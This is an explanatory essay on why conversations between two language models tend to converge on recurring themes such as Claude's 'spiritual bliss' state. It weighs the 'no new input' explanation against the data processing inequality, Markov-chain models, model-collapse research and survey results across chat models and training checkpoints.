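# Does a lack of new input make conversations between language models converge?

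## Two models in a closed conversation, and the claim that they run out of material

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text before it. Companies train these models to act as chat assistants. In ordinary use, the person's replies bring in something the model did not have, such as a correction or a change of subject.

Researchers and hobbyists have also had two copies of one model talk to each other with no person taking part. These conversations often narrow. After a few dozen messages, the models keep returning to a handful of themes, say goodbye over and over without ending the conversation, or repeat the same line to each other. This is usually called convergence, a term that also covers many separate conversations ending up in the same small range of themes, styles or phrases.

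A common explanation for convergence is that nothing new comes in, so the conversation can only rework what it already contains. This explanation combines several claims, which imply different outcomes when somebody adds something to the conversation.

### How a self-dialogue works

In a self-dialogue, a script passes each message from one instance of a model to another instance of the same model as if a user had sent it. The instances share the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and differ only in the message history that each receives. A chat model's history is a list in which every message has a label: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's own replies. The script keeps two such lists, and a run goes like this:

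1. Instance A receives a seed prompt, the opening message or instruction that starts the conversation.
2. A writes a reply. The script stores it in A's list under the assistant label and in B's list under the user label.
3. B answers what looks, from its side, like a message from a user. The script copies that answer into A's list under the user label.
4. The exchange repeats up to a turn limit, often 20 or 30.

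The script samples each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same seed prompt gives a different conversation every time and experimenters need many runs. They also choose a memory rule, which sets how much of the earlier text an instance receives at each turn. If the script keeps both lists in full, each instance receives all of it. Other rules provide only a recent window or the last message.

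The survey *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, from the MATS research programme, gave each model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", one of five open-ended seed prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and 30 turns. The role labels can affect the conversation. One reader commented on the survey that Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku often fail to accept that the other party is also Claude unless a system prompt explains the arrangement. In one run of Claude Opus 4.5, an instance said near the end that it had been the human all along.

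A set-up like this is a closed loop, because after the opening message the models receive only text they wrote. External input is any text added later that the models in the conversation did not write.

### Claude Opus 4's open-ended runs

The best-known closed conversations appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports test results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and was published with the models in May 2025. Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them minimal prompts like "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual, metaphysical or poetic style. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they commonly included Sanskrit, messages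 made of emoji, or "silence" in the form of empty space.

Word counts show how narrow the conversations became. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, about 54 times on average. Emoji use varied more. The most widespread emoji appeared in 65.5% of the transcripts and the spiral in only 16.5%, although one transcript contained 2,725 spirals.

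Anthropic's 90–100% figure describes the early turn towards philosophy, though people often quote it as the share of conversations that ended in bliss. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum post that compares possible explanations, puts the whole progression at about 100%, and Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, put it at upward of 90%. Anthropic gave no percentage for the later stages and used words like "consistently" and "most" instead. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of unofficial notes on a later re-run, lists consciousness as Opus 4's most common topic at only about 35%. If these notes are right, even the early figure may depend on how the prompts are worded or how topics are counted.

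Anthropic also tried letting the instances end the conversation, which they did after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and gratitude, and they usually ended without the spiritual exploration, the emoji or the silence. So about three quarters of a 30-turn run is probably text that the models would not have produced if they had been able to stop earlier.

Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who had both run such conversations, described part of the sequence in *Claude Finds God*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine. Bowman said the models discuss a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, then express gratitude for the talk, and then slide into bliss. If the conversation continues long enough, the manic tone subsides into many turns of almost nothing, and then perhaps a single candle emoji. This broadly fits a conversation that has run out of things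 to say, though Bowman offered it as a description and favoured a different cause. The manic stretch fits less well, because speakers with nothing left to say might be expected to trail off without first becoming more excited.

Anthropic called the end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In this literature, an attractor is a pattern that conversations tend to settle into and return to after a small disturbance, and its basin is the set of conversational states that lead there. Both terms come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, but Ko and Geiping say explicitly that they use them by analogy, so the terms don't imply a mathematical proof.

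### Who thinks the models run out of material

Most versions of the explanation are brief remarks in forum posts and comments. One commentator on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* wondered what people would do in sensory deprivation tanks if they had to talk to each other forever by radio. Another imagined two uninteresting people in neighbouring cells with nothing to do for a month. They would tell their favourite stories, maybe try to convert each other for a while, and eventually fall into ruts. Other readers pointed to things humans have and the models lack. One mentioned the "thousand interrupts" of a continuous life, and another mentioned hunger, thirst and the need for sleep, which soon return after being satisfied and so keep moving people on to new topics.

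The post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* says in passing that two models with no particular instructions and "nothing to introduce variety" will soon elaborate on the same thing over and over. Its example is a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 that begins with the nature of language models and stays close to that subject throughout.

That transcript also shows what is wrong with the simplest version of the claim that the models run out of material. In nearly every message, the model praises an image from the previous message and builds on it, but also adds a new one. The images change from a violin to a weather system, then to a receding horizon, then to melting snowflakes, with mentions of Socrates and William James along the way. All of this came from training. A closed conversation cuts off outside text, but the models still have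 everything they learned before it started, which is far more than 30 turns could use up. Two copies of Claude could move from consciousness to bridge design to the Hanseatic League without anyone's help, but in Anthropic's open-ended runs they mostly didn't change the subject like this.

So "material" has to mean something narrower, and the forum versions suggest two candidates. One is difference between the speakers. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* treats the conversation as a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying states the observer cannot see directly. The hidden states here are the two speakers' positions. Each message shifts a position with probabilities that depend on where it stood and on what the other speaker just wrote. The post suggests that some property of the conversation rises at every turn until it reaches a maximum. The candidates are simplicity, self-reference,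 confidence and being hard to contradict. Simplicity might rise, the post says, "perhaps because positions have converged leaving less to say". On this reading, two copies of one model have little to tell each other from the start.

The other possibility is a lack of interruption, where the models have plenty they could talk about but nothing forces them to change the subject. The comments about interrupts and hunger fit this explanation. If it is right, adding a paragraph about anything might be enough, whereas if the problem is a lack of difference, the addition has to give one speaker something that the other lacks or would dispute.

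Academic work has been more cautious. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models, run without system instructions or shared memory, became repetitive after some steps. It lists external intervention as a possible but unexplored way to break the repetition. The study capped each message at 50 tokens, which left sentences unfinished, and it acknowledges that longer outputs might change the pattern.

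### Necessary, sufficient, or only a matter of speed

Suppose *r* is the amount of external text that enters per turn, and *T(r)* is the number of turns before the conversation converges. The explanation can then mean any of the following.

- **Lack of input is sufficient.** *T(0)* is finite: every closed conversation converges sooner or later.
- **Lack of input is necessary.** *T(r)* is infinite once *r* rises above zero, or above some modest threshold: a conversation with a steady supply never converges.
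- **Lack of input only affects speed.** *T(r)* is finite for every *r* but grows as *r* grows: added text buys time.

The sufficiency claim can be true alongside either of the other two. The necessity claim and the speed claim can't both be true, because a conversation that converges late despite a steady supply of new input has converged without lacking input. The predictions of each claim depend on whether the experimenter adds text once or keeps adding it.

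| Claim | Text enters once, then the loop closes again | Text keeps entering | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The conversation converges again | No prediction | A closed conversation that keeps moving, however long it runs |
| Necessary | Convergence may return, since the loop is closed again | No convergence | Convergence under a steady supply |
| Speed only | Convergence comes later than it would have | Convergence still comes, later the more text enters | A steady supply that holds it off indefinitely, or one that makes no difference to timing |

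The turn limit makes this harder to test than it appears from the table. If a conversation with added text has not converged by turn 30, the text may have prevented convergence or only delayed it, and only longer runs can distinguish the two. Similarly, no finite run can refute the claim that conversations converge "sooner or later", so it is testable only once someone specifies a number of turns.

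The strongest claim that a lack of new input is enough to cause collapse comes from a commentator on the MATS survey, who fed the output of a very small model, SmolLM-135M, back into itself. The commentator concluded that with no human in the loop and fixed settings, collapse is inevitable and "the only question is the timescale". In these runs, a model that could see its last 256 tokens collapsed by step 15,000. With 64 tokens and the same sampling setting, it did not collapse during a run of 100,000 steps. Neither loop received new input, so the amount of text the model could see clearly had a large effect. The run doesn't establish whether the 64-token loop would eventually have collapsed.

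The claim that models must run out of material before they converge looks doubtful, because Anthropic saw the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of runs where the model had an assigned task or role.

None of these claims is about where a conversation ends up. Every model in a closed loop lacks new input to the same degree, so the lack of input can't explain why different models end up in different places, as they seem to. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The conversations started in a shared region and drifted apart by model. The same pattern appeared when they dropped the pro and con roles, and when they repeated some runs with other random seeds.

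Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence of separate basins than the plots and repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. All eight models in their table score above one, from 1.50 to 4.08, which Ko and Geiping read as a sign of separate basins. But the average distance already includes the model's own spread, so the score cannot fall below one, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score exactly two.

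*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes more directly between when a dialogue settles and where it ends up. A judge model sorted the dialogues into six ordered phases. Four models from four different developers reached the two spiritual and symbolic phases at the end of the scale within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Across all the models in the study, however, endpoints still clustered by model, with some overlap. Fish made much the same distinction when he said he was not too surprised to see two models go to an extreme along some dimension, but was surprised that it was so overwhelmingly this one.

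An addition can therefore delay convergence, prevent it, or send the conversation somewhere else, and a test that checks only whether the bliss talk stopped can't distinguish these outcomes. A conversation that moves from cosmic unity to an endless exchange about climbing grades has changed basins but is still stuck. If the change lasts until the run ends, it counts as a persistent escape from the old basin. But random sampling alone will lead some runs with the same start to different ends, so an experimenter needs to know how often this happens without the addition, a rate called the control floor, before attributing the escape to the added text.

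### What one can add

Experimenters have a fair range of things to put into a conversation, and they differ in which part of the explanation they test.

- **Unrelated text**, such as an encyclopedia paragraph on another subject. It interrupts without helping the discussion along. When an experimenter inserts a piece of external text at a chosen turn, that is an injection.
- **Relevant text**, such as a fact or an objection that bears on the current subject. It gives the models something to disagree about or work through.
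- **A starting topic.** Strictly this is part of the seed prompt and not external input, but it tests whether the conversation narrows because it began with almost nothing.
- **A task**, which adds a goal and usually some idea of what finishing would mean.
- **A different partner.** A second model brings other training and other habits. Its text still comes from inside the conversation, so the loop stays closed.
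- **A human turn**, which can carry new information, a change of subject and a reaction to what the models have just written, all at once.
- **An empty message.** It takes up a turn and contains nothing, which makes it the cleanest way to separate interruption from information.
- **A tool result**, such as the output of a web search or a program. This is text about the state of something outside the conversation, and it can keep changing.

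Whichever of these an experimenter picks, the comparison has to hold constant three other things that could make the models converge even without a shortage of input. One is trained agreeableness. Another is a trained character whose slight leanings compound over many turns, which is Scott Alexander's explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. The third is that the models have no way to end the conversation.

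## What probability theory says about a loop with no input

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, is an exact version of the idea that a closed conversation can only rework what it already contains. It limits what models in a closed loop can learn about the world, but not how many subjects they can talk about. Several recent papers on isolated model systems draw stronger conclusions from the inequality than it supports. Markov chains are more useful for studying when a conversation narrows and whether added text would stop it.

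### What a closed loop cannot learn

Mutual information, written *I(X;Y)*, measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*:

*I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)*

Here *H(X)* is the entropy of *X*, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains after learning *Y*. If *X* is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is one bit when *Y* is an accurate report of the result and zero when *Y* is independent of the toss.

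Suppose a witness writes the result of the toss on a note, and a clerk who has only the note makes a copy. The toss *X* affects the copy *Z* only through the note *Y*, which mathematicians write as *X → Y → Z*. The data processing inequality then holds:

*I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)*

A reader can learn as much about the toss from the copy as from the note, but never more. This is true even if the clerk is very clever or rolls dice while copying.

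In a closed loop, let *X* be whether it rained in Lisbon this morning, *Y* the model's weights together with the seed prompt, and *Z* the whole transcript. The script's random numbers for sampling are unrelated to the weather, so the rain can affect the transcript only through the weights and the seed prompt. Even if two instances discuss Lisbon's weather for a thousand turns, the transcript can't support a better guess about the rain than the weights and the seed prompt did at the start. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the general principle that "fixed processing cannot create information about an external mechanism from nothing".

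The inequality does not account for the computation needed to work something out. The prime factors of a large number contain no information beyond the number itself, yet finding them can take years. So models in a closed loop can prove a new theorem or find a contradiction that nobody had noticed, without violating the inequality.

### Why the topics need not narrow

The weights hold far more information than 30 turns could use, and sampling adds fresh randomness at every turn. Those random bits contain no information about Lisbon, but they can determine which subject comes up next. If both instances followed a seed prompt to start each message with a new subject chosen at random, the conversation could keep changing subject indefinitely without gaining any facts about the outside world.

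A conversation can also stay stuck despite new input. For example, a script could add the current outdoor temperature to every message in an endless exchange of goodbyes. The transcript would gain information about the world at every turn, but the models would keep exchanging goodbyes.

The memory rule matters too. Information can drain away along a chain only if each step discards something from the one before. If the script keeps the full transcript, the state after each turn is the old transcript *O* plus a new message *A*, and adding a variable never lowers mutual information:

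*I(X;(O,A)) ≥ I(X;O)*

The seed prompt is still there at turn 30, word for word.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) considers copies of one model that debate whether some evidence supports a claim. Shin proves that the information the debate retains about the evidence can't rise from one round to the next if the copies share their weights, the evidence appears only at the start, each round depends only on the previous round's output, and the procedure combines the copies' outputs symmetrically. Shin also proves that this information can't fall if each round keeps the earlier output and adds material produced with direct access to the evidence. The second proof relies only on keeping the earlier output, so it also applies to a closed debate with a full transcript. In such a debate, the information about the evidence therefore stays constant.

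Shin conjectures that the limit extends to a single model's long chain of reasoning, and expects more steps to mean more loss. This looks doubtful for ordinary chat models, because their context usually includes all their earlier reasoning and the source text in the prompt, so a step does not depend only on the previous one.

Shin's experiments scored answers by how well the supplied evidence supported each small claim in them. On 300 scientific claims, one debate procedure kept 88% of the accuracy of a single undebated answer, but its evidence score was 43% lower. In a five-round debate, the score fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth. A majority-vote procedure scored 1.7% of the baseline, but that result is nearly automatic because a vote count contains no claims to check.

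A procedure that looked up passages from scientific abstracts in each round recovered 98% of the baseline score. In a replication on another dataset, the same model wrote the "evidence" itself, and the procedure's advantage did not reappear. This fits the view that the text has to come from outside, although the change of dataset could also have contributed. Shin measured how well answers stuck to evidence, not whether the debates covered fewer subjects.

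### Language models as Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any language model with a limited context window (the maximum number of tokens it can read at once) is a Markov chain. Its states are all the strings of tokens that fit in the window. The number of states is finite but enormous. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the researchers count roughly 10^9632 possible transitions between states.

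At first each new token makes the text longer, so the chain never revisits an earlier state. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. The chain then approaches a stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run probabilities for every possible window of text. Zekri and colleagues prove that this distribution is unique and doesn't depend on the prompt.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves only that the chain has at least one stationary distribution. Proving that it has exactly one requires every token to have some chance of appearing at every step, so that any full window can eventually follow any other. Many scripts discard unlikely tokens or always pick the most likely one. The chain may then have several separate regions that it can't leave, and the prompt can determine which one it enters.

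In the uniqueness result, "converge" means that the chain's probabilities settle into a stationary distribution. That distribution could be spread over every subject in the language, so a conversation can keep changing the subject after the chain has reached it. The result therefore does not prove that every closed conversation settles on one subject.

The effect of temperature shows how different the two meanings are. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model on strings of zeros and ones. At a temperature of 2, its chain reached the stationary distribution after about 30 steps. At 1, it took 300 steps, and at 0.2 it still had not reached the distribution after a million.

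More randomness brings a chain to its stationary distribution sooner, but it also delays repetition. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took the first sentences of 450 documents and had models rephrase each one 50 times, giving them only the latest version each time. When the models always picked the most likely token, they soon fell into loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the models produced many more distinct sentences before repeating themselves.

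Geng and colleagues also explain why variety doesn't have to shrink. The entropy of the possible outputs can rise or fall from one step to the next, depending on the starting text and the model. But when the same process acts on two starting distributions, the difference between them can't grow, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. The process may therefore lose information about where it started without its outputs becoming less varied.

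The long-run results are also of little use for predicting a 30-turn run. Such a conversation often fits inside the window, so the full-window part of the theory doesn't apply yet. Even once the window is full, how fast the loop is guaranteed to approach its long-run behavior depends on the smallest chance of getting from one full window to another. For a window of thousands of tokens, that chance is a product of thousands of probabilities, many of them tiny, so the guarantee has no practical use.

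### A worked example with two states

A much smaller chain is more helpful for thinking about added text. The numbers here are purely illustrative and don't come from any model. Suppose a conversation is always in one of two states:

- **A:** the models are on a recurring theme, such as cosmic unity.
- **B:** they are talking about anything else.

At each turn, a conversation in B has a 0.10 chance of moving to A, and a conversation in A has a 0.02 chance of moving to B. If *a* is the chance of being in A now, the chance at the next turn is

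0.98*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*) = 0.10 + 0.88*a*

In the long run, moves into A must balance moves out of it, so 0.10(1 − *a*) = 0.02*a*, which gives *a* = 0.833. The distance from this value shrinks by a factor of 0.88 each turn. For a conversation that starts in B, the chance of being in A after *t* turns is therefore

0.833(1 − 0.88^*t*)

That is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.815 after 30. The long-run figure also applies to a single long conversation, which would spend about five sixths of its turns on the recurring theme. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the standard result that if a finite chain can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, the share of time one long run spends in each state approaches the stationary distribution.

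Suppose an experimenter inserts a paragraph at turn 30 that is certain to return the conversation to B. Ten turns later, the chance of being in A is back up to 0.60, compared with 0.83 if the experimenter had done nothing. Thirty turns after the insertion, the chances are 0.815 and 0.83. The difference halves about every five and a half turns, so a single insertion only delays the return to A.

The measured effect depends heavily on how long the run continues after the reset. If the run ends at turn 30, the chance of being in A at the end is 0.80 after a reset at turn 5, but 0.39 after a reset at turn 25. Someone who inserted the paragraph late and stopped soon afterwards could easily mistake a delay in reaching A for an escape from it.

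Steady input works differently. Suppose each turn has some chance of a reset, which replaces the ordinary move and puts the conversation in B.

| Chance of a reset at each turn | Long-run share of turns in A | Average stay in A | Chance that A has appeared by turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 50 turns | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 14.5 turns | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 8.5 turns | 94% |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 turns | 92% |
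| 0.50 | 0.09 | 2.0 turns | 79% |

With a reset chance of 0.20, the long-run share of A falls from 0.83 to 0.27 and stays there as long as the input continues. (The share is 0.34 if the models also make an ordinary move after each reset in the same turn.) In this sense, steady input prevents the conversation from settling on the theme. The effect does not begin suddenly at some threshold.

But the last column hardly changes until resets become very frequent. An experimenter who defined convergence as the first appearance of the theme would therefore conclude that steady input has almost no effect, while one who measured the share of turns spent on the theme would find a large effect. So whether steady input prevents convergence or only slows it can depend on how the experimenter defines *T(r)*, the time to convergence.

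Splitting A into two themes, consciousness and farewells, shows what determines where the conversation ends up. From B, the conversation moves to consciousness with probability 0.08 and to farewells with probability 0.02, and it leaves either theme with probability 0.02. In the long run, it spends four times as many turns on consciousness as on farewells. Resets to B make both themes rarer but leave the ratio at four to one. An addition changes where the conversation usually ends up only if it changes the transition probabilities themselves.

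A single injection can still seem to change where a conversation settles, even when the long-run probabilities stay the same. If an injected paragraph happens to push the conversation from consciousness straight into farewells, it will stay there for 50 turns on average. A run that ends 20 turns after the injection would probably count as a persistent escape.

### Where the example breaks down

The two-state chain has no memory beyond the current state. In a real conversation with full memory, the transcript keeps growing, and five messages about cosmic unity may have a different effect from fifty. Even where the chain over whole text windows is exact, sorting those windows into A and B loses detail. The two-state chain works only if every conversation in A has the same chance of leaving A.

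This could make a real conversation more likely to stay stuck than the example suggests. If the chance of leaving A is 0.10 on the first turn there and halves with each further turn, a conversation that enters A has about an 81% chance of never leaving. With a constant chance of 0.02 per turn, it always leaves eventually.

After someone injects a paragraph about bridge design at turn 30, the 30 earlier messages about consciousness are still in the transcript, so it is optimistic to assume a complete return to B. But the new paragraph stays in the transcript too, and the models may come back to it later. The effect of an injection could therefore be shorter or longer than the example suggests.

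A task is even harder to represent as a reset, because it may change the probabilities from the start. If a task lowered the chance of moving from B to A from 0.10 to 0.01, a conversation that received no text after the seed prompt would have only a 20% chance of being in A at turn 30, and 33% in the long run. So if a task keeps two models off their usual theme, that is not by itself evidence that they had lacked input.

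For reasons like these, Markov chains and the data processing inequality are more useful for suggesting experiments than for predicting their results. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) treats such mathematical results only as "motivating analogies" for its own experiments.

### Training models on their own output

Much of the formal work on isolated systems concerns repeated training rather than conversation. A model generates text, developers train the next version on that text, and the cycle repeats. The loss of variety that can follow is usually called model collapse.

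A subject can disappear through limited sampling. If it makes up a share *p* of a model's output and the developers draw *N* samples to train the next model, the chance that none of them contains the subject is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A training set of a thousand samples has about a 37% chance of missing a subject that appears, on average, once in a thousand samples. The next model has no examples to learn from, and if it loses the subject, later models trained only on its output have no examples either.

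*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this effect. They claim that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself while staying completely isolated and keeping its original level of safety. Their proof doesn't fully support this claim, because the data processing inequality implies only that information about the safety standard cannot increase, which leaves open that it stays constant. To derive a decline, they also assume that a kind of output tends to lose probability whenever the new training data contains nothing close to it. That may often be true, and their formal conclusion is accordingly about what "typically" happens.

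Another technical problem is that Wang and colleagues define the safety standard as one fixed probability distribution. Mutual information with something fixed is always zero, so the inequality is informative only if the standard could have been different. Some of their evidence also consists of selected posts and replies from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These might illustrate how agents influence each other in conversation, but they don't test a theorem about retraining.

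*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more narrowly that if each round's training data comes only from the current model and independent noise, the loop can't add information about the ability being trained. That assumption fails if the loop uses outside data or checks answers against the truth. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that limited samples and imperfect training usually cause a loss, not just a lack of gain. In one of its examples, a model being trained as a judge had no fixed rubric and had to infer the marking criteria from each conversation. Its judgements got worse even though the answers it was judging stayed the same.

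However, isolation alone doesn't always cause decline. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* points out that with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, retraining reproduces the current distribution, so the model would learn nothing new but also lose nothing.

A closed training loop can even make a model more useful. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained on their own judgements with models that had access to correct solutions. The self-trained models were generally 8–13% behind, though one variant reached 98.5% of the performance achieved with correct solutions. Self-training could make a model's first answer right more often, but it barely changed the chance of finding a right answer in 32 attempts. This suggests that training helped mostly by narrowing the model's output towards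 solutions it could already produce.

Mixing real data into each round can limit collapse by restoring things that sampling left out. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* accepts that outside signals can stabilise the process, but argues that their share at any one moment is not decisive. Mixing in real data closely resembles the steady resets in the two-state example, which suggests, but doesn't show, that a regular supply of human text would do the same for a conversation.

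The comparison is only an analogy, because retraining changes the weights and a conversation does not. The timing of outside material may also matter more in a conversation. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, found that the stage at which developers added a limited amount of external data to self-improvement training had little effect on the final result. By contrast, in the two-state conversation, moving a single reset from turn 5 to turn 25 halved the chance of being on the recurring theme at turn 30.

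A collapsed model may lose the ability to write about a rare subject, and developers then need outside data to restore it. But a stuck conversation removes no knowledge from the models, so added text only has to change the subject.

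## How conversations develop when nothing is added

An experimenter who adds text to a conversation needs to compare it with closed runs, where nothing is added. Even these runs differ a great deal in how soon they narrow and how they end.

### Two base models with very short messages

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* connected Mistral Nemo Base, a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI and NVIDIA, to Meta's Llama 2 13B. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model received only the other's latest message and replied with at most 50 tokens, and each run lasted 50 messages. There were 50 runs, each starting from a different sentence. Ten sentences each came from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels, and GPT-4o wrote the other ten.

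They compared each message with the one before it in four ways:

- **Cosine distance** compares the embeddings of two messages. It is low when the meanings are close, even if the wording differs.
- **Jaccard distance** is the share of distinct tokens that appear in only one of the two messages.
- **BLEU distance** is low when the messages share many short sequences of words.
- **Change in coherence** tracks how well the word pairs in neighbouring messages fit together, and how much that fit shifts from one step to the next.

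A rule then marked a run as converged if the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Cosine distance gave the clearest signal. The researchers chose the cutoffs by checking them against runs they had labelled by hand, so the rule doesn't independently confirm their reading of the transcripts.

By that reading, 35 of the 50 runs fell into a repetitive loop, some early and others only in the last few turns. The other 15 never looped, and some of these drifted far from the opening sentence, occasionally switching to computer code, lists or numbers. With only 50 runs, the true rate of looping could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%.

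One transcript shows how a loop can start. The opening sentence was about train stations at night, and the models moved from there to coffee shops. Then a message began "I like to go to the local grocery store" and went on to list the local pharmacy, the local post office, the local library and so on until it reached the token limit. A base model continues whatever pattern it receives, and a list like this is most likely to continue with more items. The other model could not go back to train stations because the script no longer contained anything about them.

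It seems unlikely that this happens because the two models run out of things to say. Fifty messages of 50 tokens come to at most 2,500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words, which a chat model can write in a few replies.

The result is also weak evidence of how often chat models converge, because base models are not trained to thank the user or offer further help, and the 50-token cap may also matter. The measures compare neighbouring messages, so they would miss a run in which the models alternated between two very different messages.

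### One sentence rewritten fifteen times

This kind of alternation occurs even without a conversation. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model paraphrase a human-written sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In one example, the US Senate filibuster served "as a safeguard" in the seventh version, acted "as a protection" in the eighth, and was a safeguard again in the ninth.

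To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

*τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)*

Here *Tᵢ* is the text after round *i*, and *d* is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle has a *τ* of 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove a cycle. A grid of the distances between all pairs of rounds gives better evidence, since even-numbered versions resembled each other and so did odd-numbered ones.

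The task itself explains much of this. The model sees only the latest version and has to change its wording while keeping its meaning. The version before that one does both, so the model can return to it. Wang and colleagues expected the same from any task where an earlier text is a good answer to a later one. They found two-step patterns when models repeatedly polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal or translated it back and forth, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87.

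The researchers then showed the model the previous version as well as the current one, and required the next to differ from both. The cycle grew to three steps, even though the model still received no outside information.

The cycles were hard to break. They continued when the script picked one of four prompts at random each round and when four different models took turns. A prompt asking for more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the two-step pattern remained until the text became nonsense.

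The researchers also introduced a little outside interference by changing 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Some of the drop may come from the edits themselves, since they make a text differ from an earlier version even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

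The sampling method probably made the loops stronger. In each round the script generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which favours the model's standard phrasing. Picking a candidate at random instead weakened the loops.

A long sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases, so the experiment shows that feeding text back into a model can produce repetition long before the possibilities run out. But these models were instructed not to introduce new ideas. Two models in an open conversation have no such restriction, so the result doesn't establish that their conversation must also become repetitive.

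### Different chat models, different endings

The MATS survey from early 2026 is closer to the conversations that prompted the explanation. It gave many chat models the same five open invitations and 30 turns each, and the conversations ended very differently from model to model.

GPT-5.2 instances talking to each other tended to design systems. In one run, two instances drew up a "Growth Contract" for someone's career and revised it through numbered versions. Each kept asking the other for a job function and other personal details. One pointed out that it had no job, and the other eventually filled in "engineering" and continued. The absence of a user clearly mattered here, because both instances were asking for facts that only a user could have supplied.

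Grok 4.1 Fast began producing streams of invented cosmic vocabulary. Instances of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed whether their modesty was a pose, said goodbye and exchanged empty messages. Then one instance remarked that trading silence was just another loop, and they said goodbye again. The survey's author thought this model got less stuck than the others. In other conversations in the survey, instances turned a big question into a governance framework and refined it endlessly, and some models spent 30–50% of their turns saying goodbye.

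Two readers tested GPT-4o, which the survey had left out, and neither got results that looked much like spiritual bliss. In the first reader's conversation, one instance wrote a six-step guide to consulting stakeholders, and the other restated it at similar length. The second reader ran about 30 conversations, most of which ended in bullet points about a single subject, often some future technology.

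The survey describes each model's end state as roughly consistent across the five prompts. But all five prompts are variations on "talk about whatever you like", and one reader found them "vaguely hippie-ish", which might encourage spiritual talk. Five runs are also very few. Even if all five ended the same way, the true rate for that model could be as low as about 55%. (A run that started from climbing still led GPT-5.2 into a loop, so the open prompts are probably not the whole story.)

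### The same model at different stages of training

The survey's most useful comparison is between runs of the same closed conversation at several stages of training of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. This comparison was possible because the institute publishes checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training.

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, instances of OLMo 3.1 Instruct fell into word-for-word loops of offering help and thanking each other for the offers. The loops began between turns 2 and 11. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After that stage, the model wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story with a plot that moved forward.

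The version of OLMo that reasons before it answers changed less steadily during training. At step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, it repeated a list of safety policies followed by a growing chain of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations became exact loops. Early in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for good answers, it discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations resembled a meditation session, with messages such as "Just being. Together."

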